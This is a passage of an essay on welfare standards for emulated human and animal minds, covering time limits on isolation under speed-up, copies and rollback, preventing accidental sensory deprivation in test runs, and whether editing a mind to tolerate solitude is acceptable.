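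Speed can therefore cause deprivation by itself. In the Uehiro Centre's *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, Luke Davies discusses drugs that might speed up a prisoner's mind. Outside events could not keep up, so the drug would confine prisoners "to their thoughts", which he considers a form of torture. A fast emulation that perceived the world only through a camera would be in much the same position. To avoid this, it needs virtual surroundings that run as fast as its brain.

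The operator could slow the emulation to normal speed whenever it talks to a human. This works, but it limits the average speed of the whole run. At 1,000 times normal speed, the other 22 hours of a subjective day take 79 seconds, but the two hours of conversation still take two hours. The average speed falls to about 12 times normal, and a faster computer could not raise it above 12. Someone would also have to be available to talk for 120 of every 121 minutes, day and night.

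Pausing the emulation while the human speaks saves the human no time, because they still need two hours for their share of the talking and listening. It also turns the conversation into an exchange of recorded messages, in which neither side can interrupt or see the other react. Pausing is better used when no company is available.

That leaves companions who run at the same speed, which in practice means other emulations. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that emulations who often talk to each other would benefit from similar speeds, so speeds would cluster around a few common values, and those who deal with humans would run at close to human speed. The companions also have to be near each other. According to a summary of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, two emulations running at 1,000 times normal speed need to be within 15 kilometres to meet comfortably in virtual reality. For them,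 even a signal at the speed of light would take a subjective second to travel 300 kilometres. A standard should therefore limit the delay in subjective time and let the operator choose the distance.

Companions at the same speed do not completely replace people outside. Sandberg, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Random Rights Are Bad*, argues that emulated people need access to real-time interaction to enjoy human rights, and that contact within the virtual world is not enough because the physical world controls the virtual one. Hanson objects that such a right takes away options. An emulation's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so forcing a very slow one to keep up with humans could make its life a thousand times more expensive, and perhaps nobody would then pay for it.

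His objection is a good reason not to require everyone to live at human speed. It is a weaker reason to deny them a right to ask for human speed now and then, for example to call a friend or an inspector. Slowing down a fast emulation would only cause the operator a delay. A very slow one would need a faster computer for an hour, which the operator could afford if it happened rarely.

### Does harm follow lived time?

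The formula measures how much brain activity has taken place. Using it to set limits assumes that the same activity produces the same experience at any speed. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively propose that a computation that runs in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulate a principle that subjective duration is what counts morally, but say they do not argue for it.

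Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues against a related idea, that a pain is worse if it feels longer. He first sets aside mistaken beliefs about duration, since someone who is in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off. He then examines two theories of what it is for time to feel slow. In the first, a person's thoughts speed up relative to events around them, as drivers report after accidents, but it is hard to see why faster thoughts would in themselves make a pain worse. In the second, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and more frames mean more felt time. Mogensen replies that a mind without frames seems possible, and that counting frames would give absurd results for it. If its whole experience counted as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second.

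The most persuasive case for subjective time is a thought experiment about a woman named Simone. Scientists record all the activity in her nervous system from birth to death, then replay it on one computer in under an hour and on another over decades. The replays feel the same from the inside, so many people conclude that the two lives are equally good or bad. Mogensen answers that "the same from the inside" requires matching the moments of one life to those of the other. Matching by clock time favours objective time and matching by content favours subjective time, so choosing either one means assuming the conclusion. Showing that some matching exists is not enough either, because one second of constant pain in a mind with almost no memory can be matched, moment by moment, to two seconds of it, yet two seconds are surely worse.

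Mogensen admits that he has only challenged the other side, not proved his own view. If he is right that objective duration is what counts, 15 subjective days of misery at 1,000 times normal speed are only as bad as 21.6 minutes of equally intense misery at normal speed. Likewise, a panic that lasts ten subjective minutes at one hundredth of normal speed is as bad as an equally intense one that lasts nearly 17 hours at normal speed.

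Mogensen compares pains of equal intensity, so his argument doesn't undermine the main reason for setting a limit in subjective time. Isolation gets worse as it goes on, at least for some people, and how quickly it gets worse depends on processes in the brain. After 15 days of model time, a faithful emulation will reach the state the original person would have reached on the fifteenth day, whatever speed it runs at. Mogensen's argument may change how much those days should count, but it doesn't change when the person breaks down.

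Applying whichever clock is stricter, in order to satisfy both views, would set an absurdly short limit for slow emulations. At one hundredth of normal speed, a person would reach the 15-day limit after 3.6 subjective hours alone, less than a night's sleep. A less burdensome precaution covers the worst case, in which a slow emulation is in distress. When software detects the distress, it should restore normal surroundings at once and run the emulation at the highest available speed while it recovers. This shortens the suffering on Mogensen's view and does no harm on the other.

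### Clocks inside the mind

An operator could also ask the emulated person how long they have been alone, but people in isolation are bad at judging this. In 1962 the French geologist Michel Siffre spent two months in a cave without a clock. Foer and Siffre (2008) report in *Caveman* that when his team called him out on 14 September, he thought it was 20 August. He had counted 35 days out of 60. At that rate, someone who believed they had been alone for 15 days would have been alone for nearly 26. Siffre also took five minutes to count to 120 at what he thought was one number per second.

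Siffre was one cold, highly motivated volunteer, but others have made similar errors. *Human Physiology During Exposure to the Cave Environment*, a systematic review, reports a two-month stay in which counting out two minutes took longer and longer. *Living Without Temporal Cues* describes a man living in a bunker who always thought it was earlier than it was. *Evidence for content-dependent timing of real-life events during COVID-19 crisis* cites a possible reason that William James suggested in the nineteenth century, which is that people looking back judge a period to be shorter if little happened in it. If so, an emulation in an empty room would underestimate elapsed time most when it had least to do. Its operator should give it an accurate clock and should not rely on its estimates to measure time.

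Counting neural events has a similar flaw, because deprivation can slow the events being counted. Some researchers link the frames of perception to alpha waves. In a Manitoba experiment, a week of goggles and noise slowed these waves by 1.21 cycles per second, from roughly ten. A clock that counted them would run about 12% slow, so a 15-day limit would last 17 days.

The limit for each species should come from studies of that species, and the speed factor should correct only for how fast the computer runs the emulation. Frame counting might also suggest stricter limits for some animals. Flies can see a light flicker at 200 to 350 flashes a second, while humans stop noticing at about 60, so a fly may fit more experience into a day. A drafter can set limits without settling this, because experiments on living animals take place at normal speed. If a day alone feels longer to a fly or a mouse,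 its behaviour after that day already reflects this.

Siffre's body clock, meanwhile, kept to a cycle of about 24 and a half hours, so even one living body contains clocks that run at different rates, and an emulation may contain more. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* (2025), processes beyond the electrical activity of neurons may affect experience over periods from milliseconds to years. Hormones are one example. If an operator ran the brain at 1,000 times normal speed but left the body model at normal speed, a surge of stress hormone that takes an hour to clear would last 42 subjective days. A lamp that was on for 12 hours a day by the laboratory clock would stay on for 500 subjective days at a time.

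The standard should therefore require the brain, body and surroundings to advance together in model time. If a model leaves out a slow process altogether, that process doesn't advance at all, and a hormone level, for example, might stay where it was at the scan. Nobody knows whether the missing process would have made isolation worse or helped the person get used to it, so the operator should not be allowed extra days of isolation for leaving it out.

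### Pauses, copies and rollback

A pause does not add to the time spent alone, but it should not restart the count either. If the operator pauses someone for a year on the fourteenth day of isolation, that person wakes up still on the fourteenth day. A copy also inherits the days the original has spent in isolation, because its brain is in the state that the isolation produced.

This settles what each copy has been through, but not how much isolation an operator may cause in total.

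| What the operator does | Longest spell in any one run | Days alone, all runs added |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates a person for 14 days, pauses for a year, then isolates for one more day | 15 | 15 |
| Makes one copy on day 10 and isolates both for five more days | 15 | 20 |
| Makes copies on day 10 until there are 1,000 people, and isolates all of them for five more days | 15 | 5,010 |
| Isolates a person for 14 days and rolls back to the start, 100 times in all | 14 | 1,400 |

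No run in this table exceeds 15 days, and in the last case nobody remembers being alone, although somebody lived through each fortnight. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If they are right, the 100 fortnights contain nearly four years of isolation.

One solution is to make all runs of the same person, including those the operator has since erased, share a single allowance of 15 subjective days. After 40 subjective days of company, a copy would count as a separate person with its own allowance. The 40 days are also a convention, taken from New York's cap of 20 days of isolation in any 60. Under this rule, two copies made on day 10 would have five days left between them, and the second run of a 14-day study would have to stop after one day.

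The allowance is shared because copying and rollback would otherwise let an operator multiply one person's isolation with almost no effort, even if that person copes badly. A copy could still fairly object that the existence of another copy does not make it lonelier.

*The Age of Em* predicts that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, so very short periods could be repeated many times. Replaying five minutes alone after a pleasant evening probably harms nobody, however often it happens, but 4,320 replays of five minutes from the fourteenth day of isolation add up to 15 days of the worst part. The allowance could therefore exclude runs that start soon after company and end within a day, and count all others in full.

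### What to log

Time limits should be measured in model time, which the software should record continuously for every run, along with the saved state from which the run started. The operator should also log wall-clock time, to show how long a slow emulation's distress lasted in the outside world and how long a paused person has been away from friends who were not paused.

Bradley and Saad's fictional emulation, Emma, shows how much such a log might have to record. Her makers put her through about ten million subjective years of testing and correction in just under two calendar years, with frequent memory erasure and rollback. Her performance drops sharply if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset, so ten million years would take at least 100,000 restarts. If a single run covered all those years in the same calendar time, 15 subjective days would pass in about a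 quarter of a second, and an inspector who took ten minutes to answer an alarm would arrive 95 subjective years late. Even at 1,000 times normal speed, the inspector would arrive a subjective week late. The software therefore has to enforce the limit itself and pause the run when nobody can provide company in time.

An operator could still cheat by speeding up the emulated brain relative to the model's clock. If every process in the brain ran twice as fast in model time, the log would record half the isolation that the person had lived through. Inspectors should check for this, for example by comparing the emulation's reaction times and brain rhythms with recordings of the original person made before the scan. They should do so while the emulation has company and normal surroundings, since isolation can change both measures.

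## Preventing deprivation during tests, debugging and idle running

An operator can also breach the standard by accident. A graphics server might crash overnight, an engineer might start the brain model before the body model has loaded, or someone might go home and leave a finished test running. The standard therefore has to cover accidental as well as deliberate isolation.

### Paused or merely idle

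Model time stops while an emulation is paused but continues while it runs with little input, so an accident can resemble a sensory deprivation experiment only in the second case.

Ordinary monitoring tools don't reliably show whether an emulated person is halted or awake. A status page may list a program as "running" while it waits for a message and computes nothing, or list an emulated person as "idle" because she has no task, though she is wide awake. An inspector should check the model clock and the input log instead. The last column of this table assumes a faithful emulation that can have experiences.

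| State of the run | Does the software compute brain activity? | Could the emulation experience anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No | Presumably not |
| Start-up without a body | Not while the model loads, but from the first time step onwards | Yes, from the first time step |
| "Resting-state" run | Yes | Yes, possibly with no senses at all |
| One sense off, to find a fault | Yes | Yes, including sudden blindness or deafness |
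| Dropped connection to the body | Only if the brain model doesn't wait for the body | Darkness and silence, or a frozen scene |
| Forgotten process | Yes | Yes, until someone notices |
| Step-by-step execution | Briefly, at each step | Very little in total |

When the connection between a brain model and its body drops, the effect depends on how the software was written. If the model waits for the body's next message, it pauses. If it doesn't wait, the software has to replace the missing signals. Sending zeros would produce darkness and silence. Repeating the last signal would produce a scene that never changes, which is closer to the goggles and noise that did more harm than darkness and silence at Manitoba.

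In step-by-step execution, an engineer inspects the result of each step before running the next. If each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of model time and the engineer runs one step a second, eight hours of work add up to less than three seconds of subjective time. The danger is greater afterwards, if the engineer presses "continue" and forgets that the model still has no body.

### Brain models that already run without a body

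Many large brain simulations run with little or no sensory input. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that consistently linking models to bodies and interactive surroundings was "not yet standard practice".

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as a human brain has, which they ran on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Random background signals keep its neurons active. The model is meant to reproduce the brain's "resting state", both in health and in epilepsy. In brain scanning, that term refers to the state of a volunteer who lies still with no task but can hear the scanner and feel the table. CerebroSim has no body to provide such sensations, although the activity that Feng and colleagues plot comes from the part of the cortex that handles touch.

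In November 2025 the Allen Institute released a video of a simulated mouse cortex that was also "in resting state". The simulation has almost ten million neurons and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and a detailed representation of sensory input.

Some large models are given a task. In *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) gave their cerebellum model a task in which the eyes follow a moving scene. But the cerebellum simulation that ran 600 times slower than real time reproduced only resting activity.

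Few people think any of these models is conscious. CerebroSim is not a copy of any person's brain. Its builders used scans to estimate how many neurons each region has and how strongly regions connect, but the software generates the individual connections at random. The connections never change, so the model has no memories and cannot form any. Arkhipov also warns that a simulation can run successfully and still leave things out or get them wrong. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Seth (2026) takes a view close to Ned Block's, that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Unlike the other reasons for doubt, this one would not weaken as models improve.

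An emulation of an adult might be conscious even while it receives no sensory input. Long and Resnik (2025), in *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, separate two versions of the claim that consciousness needs sensory input. In one, a brain needs input at the time, and in the other, it needs input while it develops. CerebroSim has had neither. An emulation of an adult would meet the developmental condition, because the original brain grew up with working senses, and Long and Resnik think the requirement for current input may be too strict.

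Colombo and colleagues found slow waves in isolated cortex, which suggests that a faithful version of the mouse cortex model might fall into something like deep sleep. CerebroSim includes the brainstem and other deep structures, so a faithful version of it would be more likely to stay awake.

Researchers are getting used to running brain models in ways that could be cruel if the models were faithful. Bradley and Saad observe that scientists already use large simulations to study diseases, often seemingly without ethical reflection. They cite a Parkinson's disease study that mentions in passing that virtual interventions have no limitations.

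### Half-working minds

Bradley and Saad's fictional Emma is in a bad state long before she can pass any test. Her makers combine the brain scans of thousands of people, so at first her processing is "highly dysfunctional" and she hardly has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, her mind works about as well as that of someone who is dreaming or psychotic. Bradley and Saad think she plausibly has fragmentary sensations, emotions and thoughts by then. She needs about another million years to think coherently.

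They argue that her makers wrong her by putting her in states of confusion and mental impairment. They also consider deleting early versions wrongful destruction, and reject self-defence as an excuse because a mind in that condition threatens nobody.

An emulation of a single person would not start from an average of thousands, but engineers would probably still have to adjust many settings before it worked properly. Until then, it might be unable to use an exit control or report that it had gone blind. Monitoring might not help much either. Bradley and Saad point out that some of Emma's states lie far outside the normal human range, so neuroscientists may not recognise suffering in them. Emma's makers also have more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself.

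A standard should therefore not exempt a model just because it doesn't work yet. Early runs should be short, and engineers should first test as much as they can on separate parts of the model.

Emma's confinement is a different kind of wrong. Once she can think coherently, her makers tell her what she is. She says she would prefer to leave the research centre, but security measures stop her whenever she tries. Bradley and Saad argue that giving her more freedom inside her virtual surroundings would not make this right, because imprisoning an innocent person is wrong even in pleasant conditions.

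The comparison isn't exact, since governments do quarantine innocent people who carry dangerous infections. But quarantine usually lasts weeks, and Emma's makers, unlike the government, created the danger they are guarding against. A minimum of input and company limits how bad confinement can get, but it doesn't give an operator the right to confine anyone.

### A procedure for test runs

These six steps would prevent most accidental deprivation. The numbers are guesses.

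1. Before the run, the operator records which senses and companions the emulation will have, what could cut them off, who is on duty and when the run will end. The software pauses the run at that time unless someone renews it.
2. Engineers test the body and a basic environment with a simple program in place of the brain. They then load the brain model, connect it, and only afterwards let model time advance.
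3. The software pauses the emulation at once if all input fails, and after ten subjective minutes if one major sense fails.
4. The operator caps the speed during debugging.
5. The software logs input, contact and pauses in model time.
6. After a breach, someone independent finds the cause, and the operator stops every run with the same fault until engineers have fixed it.

The second step is already feasible for small models. *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks* describes a rodent brain model of about one million neurons running with a simulated body. A mouse brain has about 70 times as many neurons. Each benchmark run covered one second of simulated time to save energy. That would also be a sensible length for the first tests of a model that might feel something.

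Research on revived pig brains offers a precedent for the third step. According to Long and Resnik, the researchers monitored the brains' electrical activity and kept anaesthetics ready in case it began to resemble that of a conscious brain. Pausing an emulation is a better safeguard than anaesthetics because it takes effect immediately and has no side effects.

The monitoring program should run separately from the brain and body models. The brain model should run only while it receives a regular signal from the monitor, so that it stops if the monitor crashes. The monitor could check that the body model's messages are still arriving and that the view changes when the head turns. It should not treat darkness or silence as a failure, because it would then pause people who had gone to bed.

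For the fourth step, the operator can work out a cap:

maximum speed factor = longest acceptable gap in subjective time ÷ longest response time in wall-clock time

If a gap of one subjective hour is acceptable and the engineer on duty needs up to 30 minutes to respond, the emulation can run at no more than twice normal speed. If nobody will be there for ten hours, the cap is one tenth of normal speed, and the operator might as well pause the emulation overnight.

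### Ten hours without sight

Suppose an operator runs an emulated man at 500 times normal speed to study how his memories fade over several months. He shares a virtual flat with a friend who runs at the same speed. One evening, a software update breaks the link to the graphics server, and the man's body model keeps repeating the last image it received. By the time an engineer notices the next morning, ten hours later, the man has been seeing the same image for 5,000 subjective hours, or about 208 days.

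For almost seven months, the man has seen the same view of his kitchen whichever way he turns. Closing his eyes doesn't help, because the frozen signals go straight to his visual neurons. His friend reported the fault within minutes, but to an address that nobody reads at night. The monitoring page shows a normal processor load and a steady stream of images.

He could still hear, touch and talk to his friend, so the deprivation was partial, and no experiment shows what seven months of it would do to someone. If his friend had been missing too, he would have passed the 15-day limit on isolation by 21:43.

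| Safeguard in place | Subjective time with a frozen view |
|---|---|
| None | 208 days |
| An engineer who responds within 30 minutes | 10.4 days |
| Speed capped at normal | 10 hours |
| Automatic pause after ten subjective minutes | 10 minutes |

The automatic pause would take effect after 1.2 seconds of wall-clock time. The engineer on call, who would be an adequate safeguard at normal speed, would arrive after more than ten subjective days.

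The operator should repair the man's sight, tell him what happened and ask what he wants, rather than restore him to the state saved at nine o'clock and say nothing. Rollback would remove only his memory of those months, and he is the most important witness to them. He might well choose to forget, but his friend would also have to agree, under the rule on rolling back companions. The 208 days should stay in the log whatever they decide.

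The operator might instead offer him a long and pleasant life as compensation. That would be decent, but Bradley and Saad argue that later benefits do not erase a wrong, just as past favours to a colleague do not justify punching them. Compensation also has to go to the person who was harmed, so if engineers delete a harmed early version, the happiness of a later one does not compensate it. Keeping every harmed version as a backup avoids deletion, but someone then has to decide what eventually happens to the backups.

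### When silence is defensible

Some experiments require cutting off sensory input. An engineer may have to cut off vision to find out whether a fault lies in the eyes or the brain, and a neuroscientist may want to know how brain activity changes when input stops. Some of this work can avoid deprivation. To find a fault, for example, the engineer can often replace the live signal with a recording of normal input.

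Another option is to make the emulation unconscious first. Long and Resnik recommend anaesthetics for revived brains, and want ethics boards to work out how such precautions would affect the results. An emulation would need a simulated anaesthetic, which would work only if the model reproduced the drug's effects correctly. Doctors have sometimes failed to notice that an anaesthetic was not working in a living patient, so runs under simulated anaesthetic also need a time limit.

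An exemption would be defensible if the run fits one of three descriptions that the standard sets out in advance:

- A technical test without normal input lasts no more than one subjective minute. All copies of the same person or animal share a total of one hour.
- An emulated person has agreed to the session, can end it at any moment, and spends at most two subjective hours in it, the longest session in the flotation trials.
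- Independent tests indicate that the model is in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, and the run lasts no more than one subjective day.

None of these depends on how valuable the results would be, so the standard would still forbid a team from keeping an emulated mouse awake without input for a week, even to learn why some patients in intensive care become delirious. The team might argue that a less careful rival will do it anyway. Responding to a similar argument, Bradley and Saad say that if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race they all feared. The team could still study the mouse asleep, or observe patients who are already delirious.

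## Editing a mind to tolerate isolation instead of providing company

An operator required to provide a companion for every emulation might look for a cheaper alternative. Loneliness is a process in the brain, and an emulation's brain is software. If engineers could switch that process off, the operator could argue that the emulation no longer needs company and that the requirement no longer applies.

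The patent document *Neurokinin antagonists and uses thereof* already suggests something similar for living people. It covers the use of certain drugs against the symptoms of isolation stress, and lists solitary confinement as one of the causes.

### Four kinds of edit

Removing the distress would stop the emulation from feeling bad when it is alone, but it might still need company, just as a person taking a drug that suppresses appetite still needs food. In a mouse, engineers might try to remove the distress by silencing the neurons in the hypothalamus that are active during isolation. Removing the need is harder, because the emulation's mood, thinking, sleep and health would all have to be as good alone as in company.

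Removing the memory of isolation doesn't make the isolation any less bad. Rollback does this crudely, and the shared allowance of isolated days already covers it. A more precise edit could keep what the emulation had learned and delete only the memory of loneliness. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's makers find that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. An emulation who believed this would never complain about having spent the previous month alone, but she might still suffer from it. *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice*, a review, reports that isolation can change a mouse's brain in ways that outlast the isolation. A person with such changes could be jumpy or hostile without knowing why.

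The last option is to copy only people who already like solitude, without editing anyone. Robin Hanson expects that in a competitive economy most emulations will be copies of the few people whose copies are most productive. If company costs money, competition would also favour people who work well alone. This option is the least objectionable of the four, and it makes operators less likely to run many copies of someone who breaks down when alone. But people who enjoy solitude have usually chosen it and can end it, and enjoying quiet weekends may not predict how someone would cope with a year alone. Operators should be free to copy people who consent, but should still have to offer the copies company.

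### What a drug did for isolated mice

The most relevant experiment on removing the distress of isolation is in *The neuropeptide Tac2 controls a distributed brain state* (Zelikowsky, Hui and colleagues, 2018), which compared male mice kept alone for two weeks with others living in groups. The isolated mice attacked a submissive intruder and reacted more strongly to electric shocks. They also stayed frozen after a threat such as a dark disk looming overhead had passed, while the group-housed mice stopped freezing when the disk disappeared. One day alone had none of these effects.

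Two weeks alone also made the gene Tac2 three to eight times as active in some parts of the brain. Tac2 produces the signalling molecule neurokinin B. When Zelikowsky and colleagues blocked the molecule's receptor with the drug osanetant shortly before each test, nearly all the effects of isolation shrank or disappeared.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave mice the drug every day during the two weeks, then tested them a day after the last dose. The mice still showed no extra aggression or prolonged freezing, so the drug seems to have prevented these changes, not just hidden them. The treated mice could return to their old cagemates without fighting, while untreated mice attacked theirs. The treated mice also reacted less to shocks, but with six mice per group that drop could be due to chance.

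This supports the operator's proposal, but it doesn't show that the treated mice no longer needed company. The drug experiments measured behaviour in short tests. They did not test whether a treated mouse still looked for company while it was alone, whether it stayed healthy, or what months of isolation would do. They also don't show whether the drug prevents other changes that isolation causes in the brain. The review *Friend of the Devil* describes an experiment in which 28 days alone made several genes less active in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, which are important for memory and planning.

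An edit can also remove one sign of distress and leave another. When Zelikowsky and colleagues put the drug into one part of the hypothalamus, the mice stopped attacking intruders but still froze for too long after a threat. Putting it into the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis made the freezing normal, but the attacks continued. An operator who edited only the hypothalamus would have a calm mouse that was still abnormally afraid. According to *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, when marmosets were separated from their partners for seven hours, blocking a receptor involved in stress reduced the rise in their cortisol, a stress hormone, but did not affect their alarm calls.

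Later results make osanetant look less promising. *Social isolation and aggression training lead to escalated aggression* studied mice that were both isolated and trained to fight, and found that drugs acting on the same receptor had only mild effects. A drug that activates the receptor made the mice spend less time on aggression, the opposite of what one would expect. Neuroscience News' *Tac2* reports that osanetant had opposite effects on the recall of traumatic events in male and female mice. An edit tested only on males could therefore make females worse.

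### Blind hens

Philosophers have argued for decades about altering farm animals to suit their conditions. Rollin (1996), in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture*, proposed a rule called conservation of welfare. The rule allows people to change an animal's nature, which Rollin calls its telos, as long as its welfare doesn't decline. Shriver (2020), in *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*, quotes an earlier version, under which engineered animals should be "no worse off, in terms of suffering" than their parent stock.

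The rule's outcome depends on which animal the altered one is compared with. If the parent stock already live in misery, almost any change that dulls their feelings will pass. An operator would like to compare an edited mouse living alone with an unedited mouse living alone. The drafter should insist on comparing it with an unedited mouse that has company, because without the edit the operator would have to provide that company.

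Blind hens are the standard example in this debate. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* explains that two researchers, Ali and Cheng, suggested using them to produce eggs because they believed farmers would earn more and the hens would live better. No commercial breeder has taken up the idea. In *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011) compared 20 genetically blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. The blind chicks seemed less stressed by social isolation, which is the effect an operator would want. But they weighed less, pecked at the air and walked in circles, and Collins and colleagues concluded that their welfare was probably worse.

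Many people would still object if the blind chicks had thrived, but Thompson (2008), in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, finds that attempts to justify this intuition have relied on fallacies or assumed their conclusions. His slides *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?* distinguish reducing an animal's senses, eliminating its drives and altering its typical behaviour. Eliminating an emulated mouse's drive for company might remove the need, while altering its behaviour might only hide it.

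In 2009 Shriver made the more limited proposal of engineering livestock that would still detect injuries but mind them less. The equivalent for loneliness would be a mouse that notices it is alone and looks for company without suffering. It is unclear whether detection can be separated so neatly from suffering. Bradley and Saad think disabling Emma's pain centre would probably impair her ability to function.

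Rollin's critics disagree about what his rule leaves out. In *Beyond Welfare*, Ortiz argues that respect for an animal's dignity is a reason not to remove abilities normal for its species, even if it would feel better without them, though other reasons can outweigh this one. In *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation*, Milligan (2022) accepts that a practical approach to welfare might allow such changes but thinks Rollin overlooks some important harms. Kramer and Meijboom (2021) point out that we may not know whether a change improves welfare until people have tested the change and agreed on what welfare is.

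The practical argument for altering farm animals is that better farms are expensive. This argument is much weaker for an emulated mouse, because its operator can provide company by emulating another mouse.

### Preferences that adapt

Someone who says she doesn't mind being alone may have come to feel that way because she had no choice. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated such adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's contentment is poor evidence that it is better off without grapes. Elster distinguished this from deliberately changing one's own desires, as a Stoic might try to do. An edit to tolerate isolation is more like the Stoic's project if someone plans it and asks for it while she has friends around her, but it may be more like the fox's change of mind if she asks after months alone.

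Martha Nussbaum wrote about women in India who had become used to severe deprivation. She concluded that governments should guarantee people certain opportunities and not just ask whether they are satisfied. One of these is "affiliation", being able to live with other people and care about them. People remain free not to use this opportunity. A rule that requires operators to offer company, and lets emulated people refuse it, follows the same approach.

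### Contented servants

A created mind might never have wanted company, unlike one edited to stop wanting it. Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make artificial people with any built-in desires, including a person who loves doing laundry. Petersen argues that making this person need not wrong her. Evolution gave us our desires without asking us, and she can reflect on hers just as we can on ours. She can't complain that she should have been a sculptor, because setting the machine to make a sculptor would have produced somebody else. If she reasoned her way out of loving laundry, it would be wrong to make her continue, and if the laundry ran out, we would have to provide more. Petersen admits that the idea sometimes still seems "ethically fishy".

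In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) reply with the example of a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel that is eager to be eaten. The cow is as intelligent as the diners and its life is worth as much as theirs, but it doesn't see this. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its makers for giving it too little self-respect. They also argue that a mind able to reflect on its values must have time to explore them and perhaps change them. They compare two conscious space probes that each fly happily into the sun to study it. One has wanted this since its first moment, while the other grew up, went to school and chose it as a career. They think only the second really owns its choice.

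Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, adds that self-respect is valuable in itself, however the mind developed. He concedes that a classical utilitarian will probably disagree, since a world of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing such servants violates their autonomy, and Schwitzgebel reports that Chomanski considers designing them manipulative.

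The objection about self-respect doesn't fit solitude well, because a hermit may think highly of herself. It would apply to an edit that made someone accept isolation because she thought her operator's savings mattered more than her life. The demand for time to explore one's values is harder to satisfy, because Schwitzgebel and Garza's second probe developed its values partly by meeting others who lived differently, which an isolated mind can't do.

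Petersen's argument helps the operator less than it seems to, because it concerns people whose desires are there from the start. Petersen distinguishes this case from "brainwashing a person with contrary desires already in place". An emulation is a copy of someone who already had desires, which for most people include a desire for company.

### Three cases

An emulated mathematician wants to spend a subjective year working alone on a proof, and asks engineers to switch off her loneliness until she finishes. She has friends, and she has had a lifetime to form her values. Neither Petersen nor Schwitzgebel and Garza give a strong reason to refuse her. But her employer may have made the edit a condition of the job, or she may agree to continue only because of the edit. Bradley and Saad point out that consent at one stage doesn't guarantee consent later if the mind changes drastically in between.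 The engineers should therefore reverse the edit after a short trial, while her friends are with her, and ask her again whether she wants it.

In the second case, a man agrees to have his brain copied but not altered. Before the first run, a firm removes his wish for company from the scan, then leaves the emulation to process invoices alone. The emulation is cheerful. The firm says it hasn't brainwashed anyone, because no running emulation ever had the wish. But if the emulation is the same person as the man, the firm changed him without asking. If it is somebody new, the firm still used the man's scan in a way he had not agreed to, and could have run it unaltered and provided company. A rule that covered only running emulations would encourage operators to do all their editing before the first run.

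His cheerfulness is also weak evidence, because the company controls it. Chomanski imagines an implant that lets someone else change a person's mood, intelligence and personality at will. He thinks giving someone this power would be acceptable if everybody could be trusted to act justly, but not in a world of selfish and cruel people. Real operators are somewhere in between, so they shouldn't be able to edit away complaints against them.

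The third case is an emulated mouse, which cannot request or refuse an edit. Editing it could let the laboratory avoid running a second mouse that might suffer, but only if the edit actually removes the first mouse's need for company.

### Three possible rules

| Rule | The mathematician | The man with the invoices | The mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the edits | May still work alone, but has to bear the loneliness | Protected | Protected, though a good edit might have spared a second mouse |
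| Permit them with consent | Gets the edit | Protected, unless the company can engineer his consent | No answer, since it cannot consent |
| Permit them only if tests show that the need is gone | Has to wait for the tests | Unprotected once an edit passes | Edited once an edit passes |

No single rule handles all three cases well. For people, the drafter should require consent and add that an edit never reduces the company an operator must offer. This wouldn't harm the mathematician, because she could still refuse the company. It would also remove the operator's main reason to pressure her into the edit, which is to save money. Engineers could still treat someone's severe loneliness if she asked them to.

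For animals, the drafter should make company the default until an edit passes two tests. First, edited mice living alone should do as well as edited mice living with others, which would suggest that they no longer need company. Second, the edited mice living alone should do as well as unedited mice living with others, which would show that the edit hasn't damaged them in some other way.

Suppose researchers could score welfare out of ten, and unedited mice with company score 8, while edited mice score 5 with or without company. The edited mice pass the first comparison because they no longer benefit from company, but they fail the second because they are worse off than ordinary mice, just as the blind chicks seemed worse off than ordinary chicks.

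The score shouldn't include any signal that the edit changes directly. If engineers have silenced the isolation neurons, low activity in those neurons isn't evidence that the mind is unharmed. Researchers should measure sleep, learning, stress hormones and reactions to threats, and test both sexes. They should also reverse the edit at the end, as Zelikowsky and colleagues did by stopping the drug, to see whether the edit had been hiding damage.

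Tests of an edit should last at least two weeks, and preferably months, because Zelikowsky and colleagues found no change after one day of isolation. The draft clause on social contact lets an operator separate an emulated animal for at most seven days, so researchers should start with drugs in living mice, which some laboratories already house alone for other reasons.
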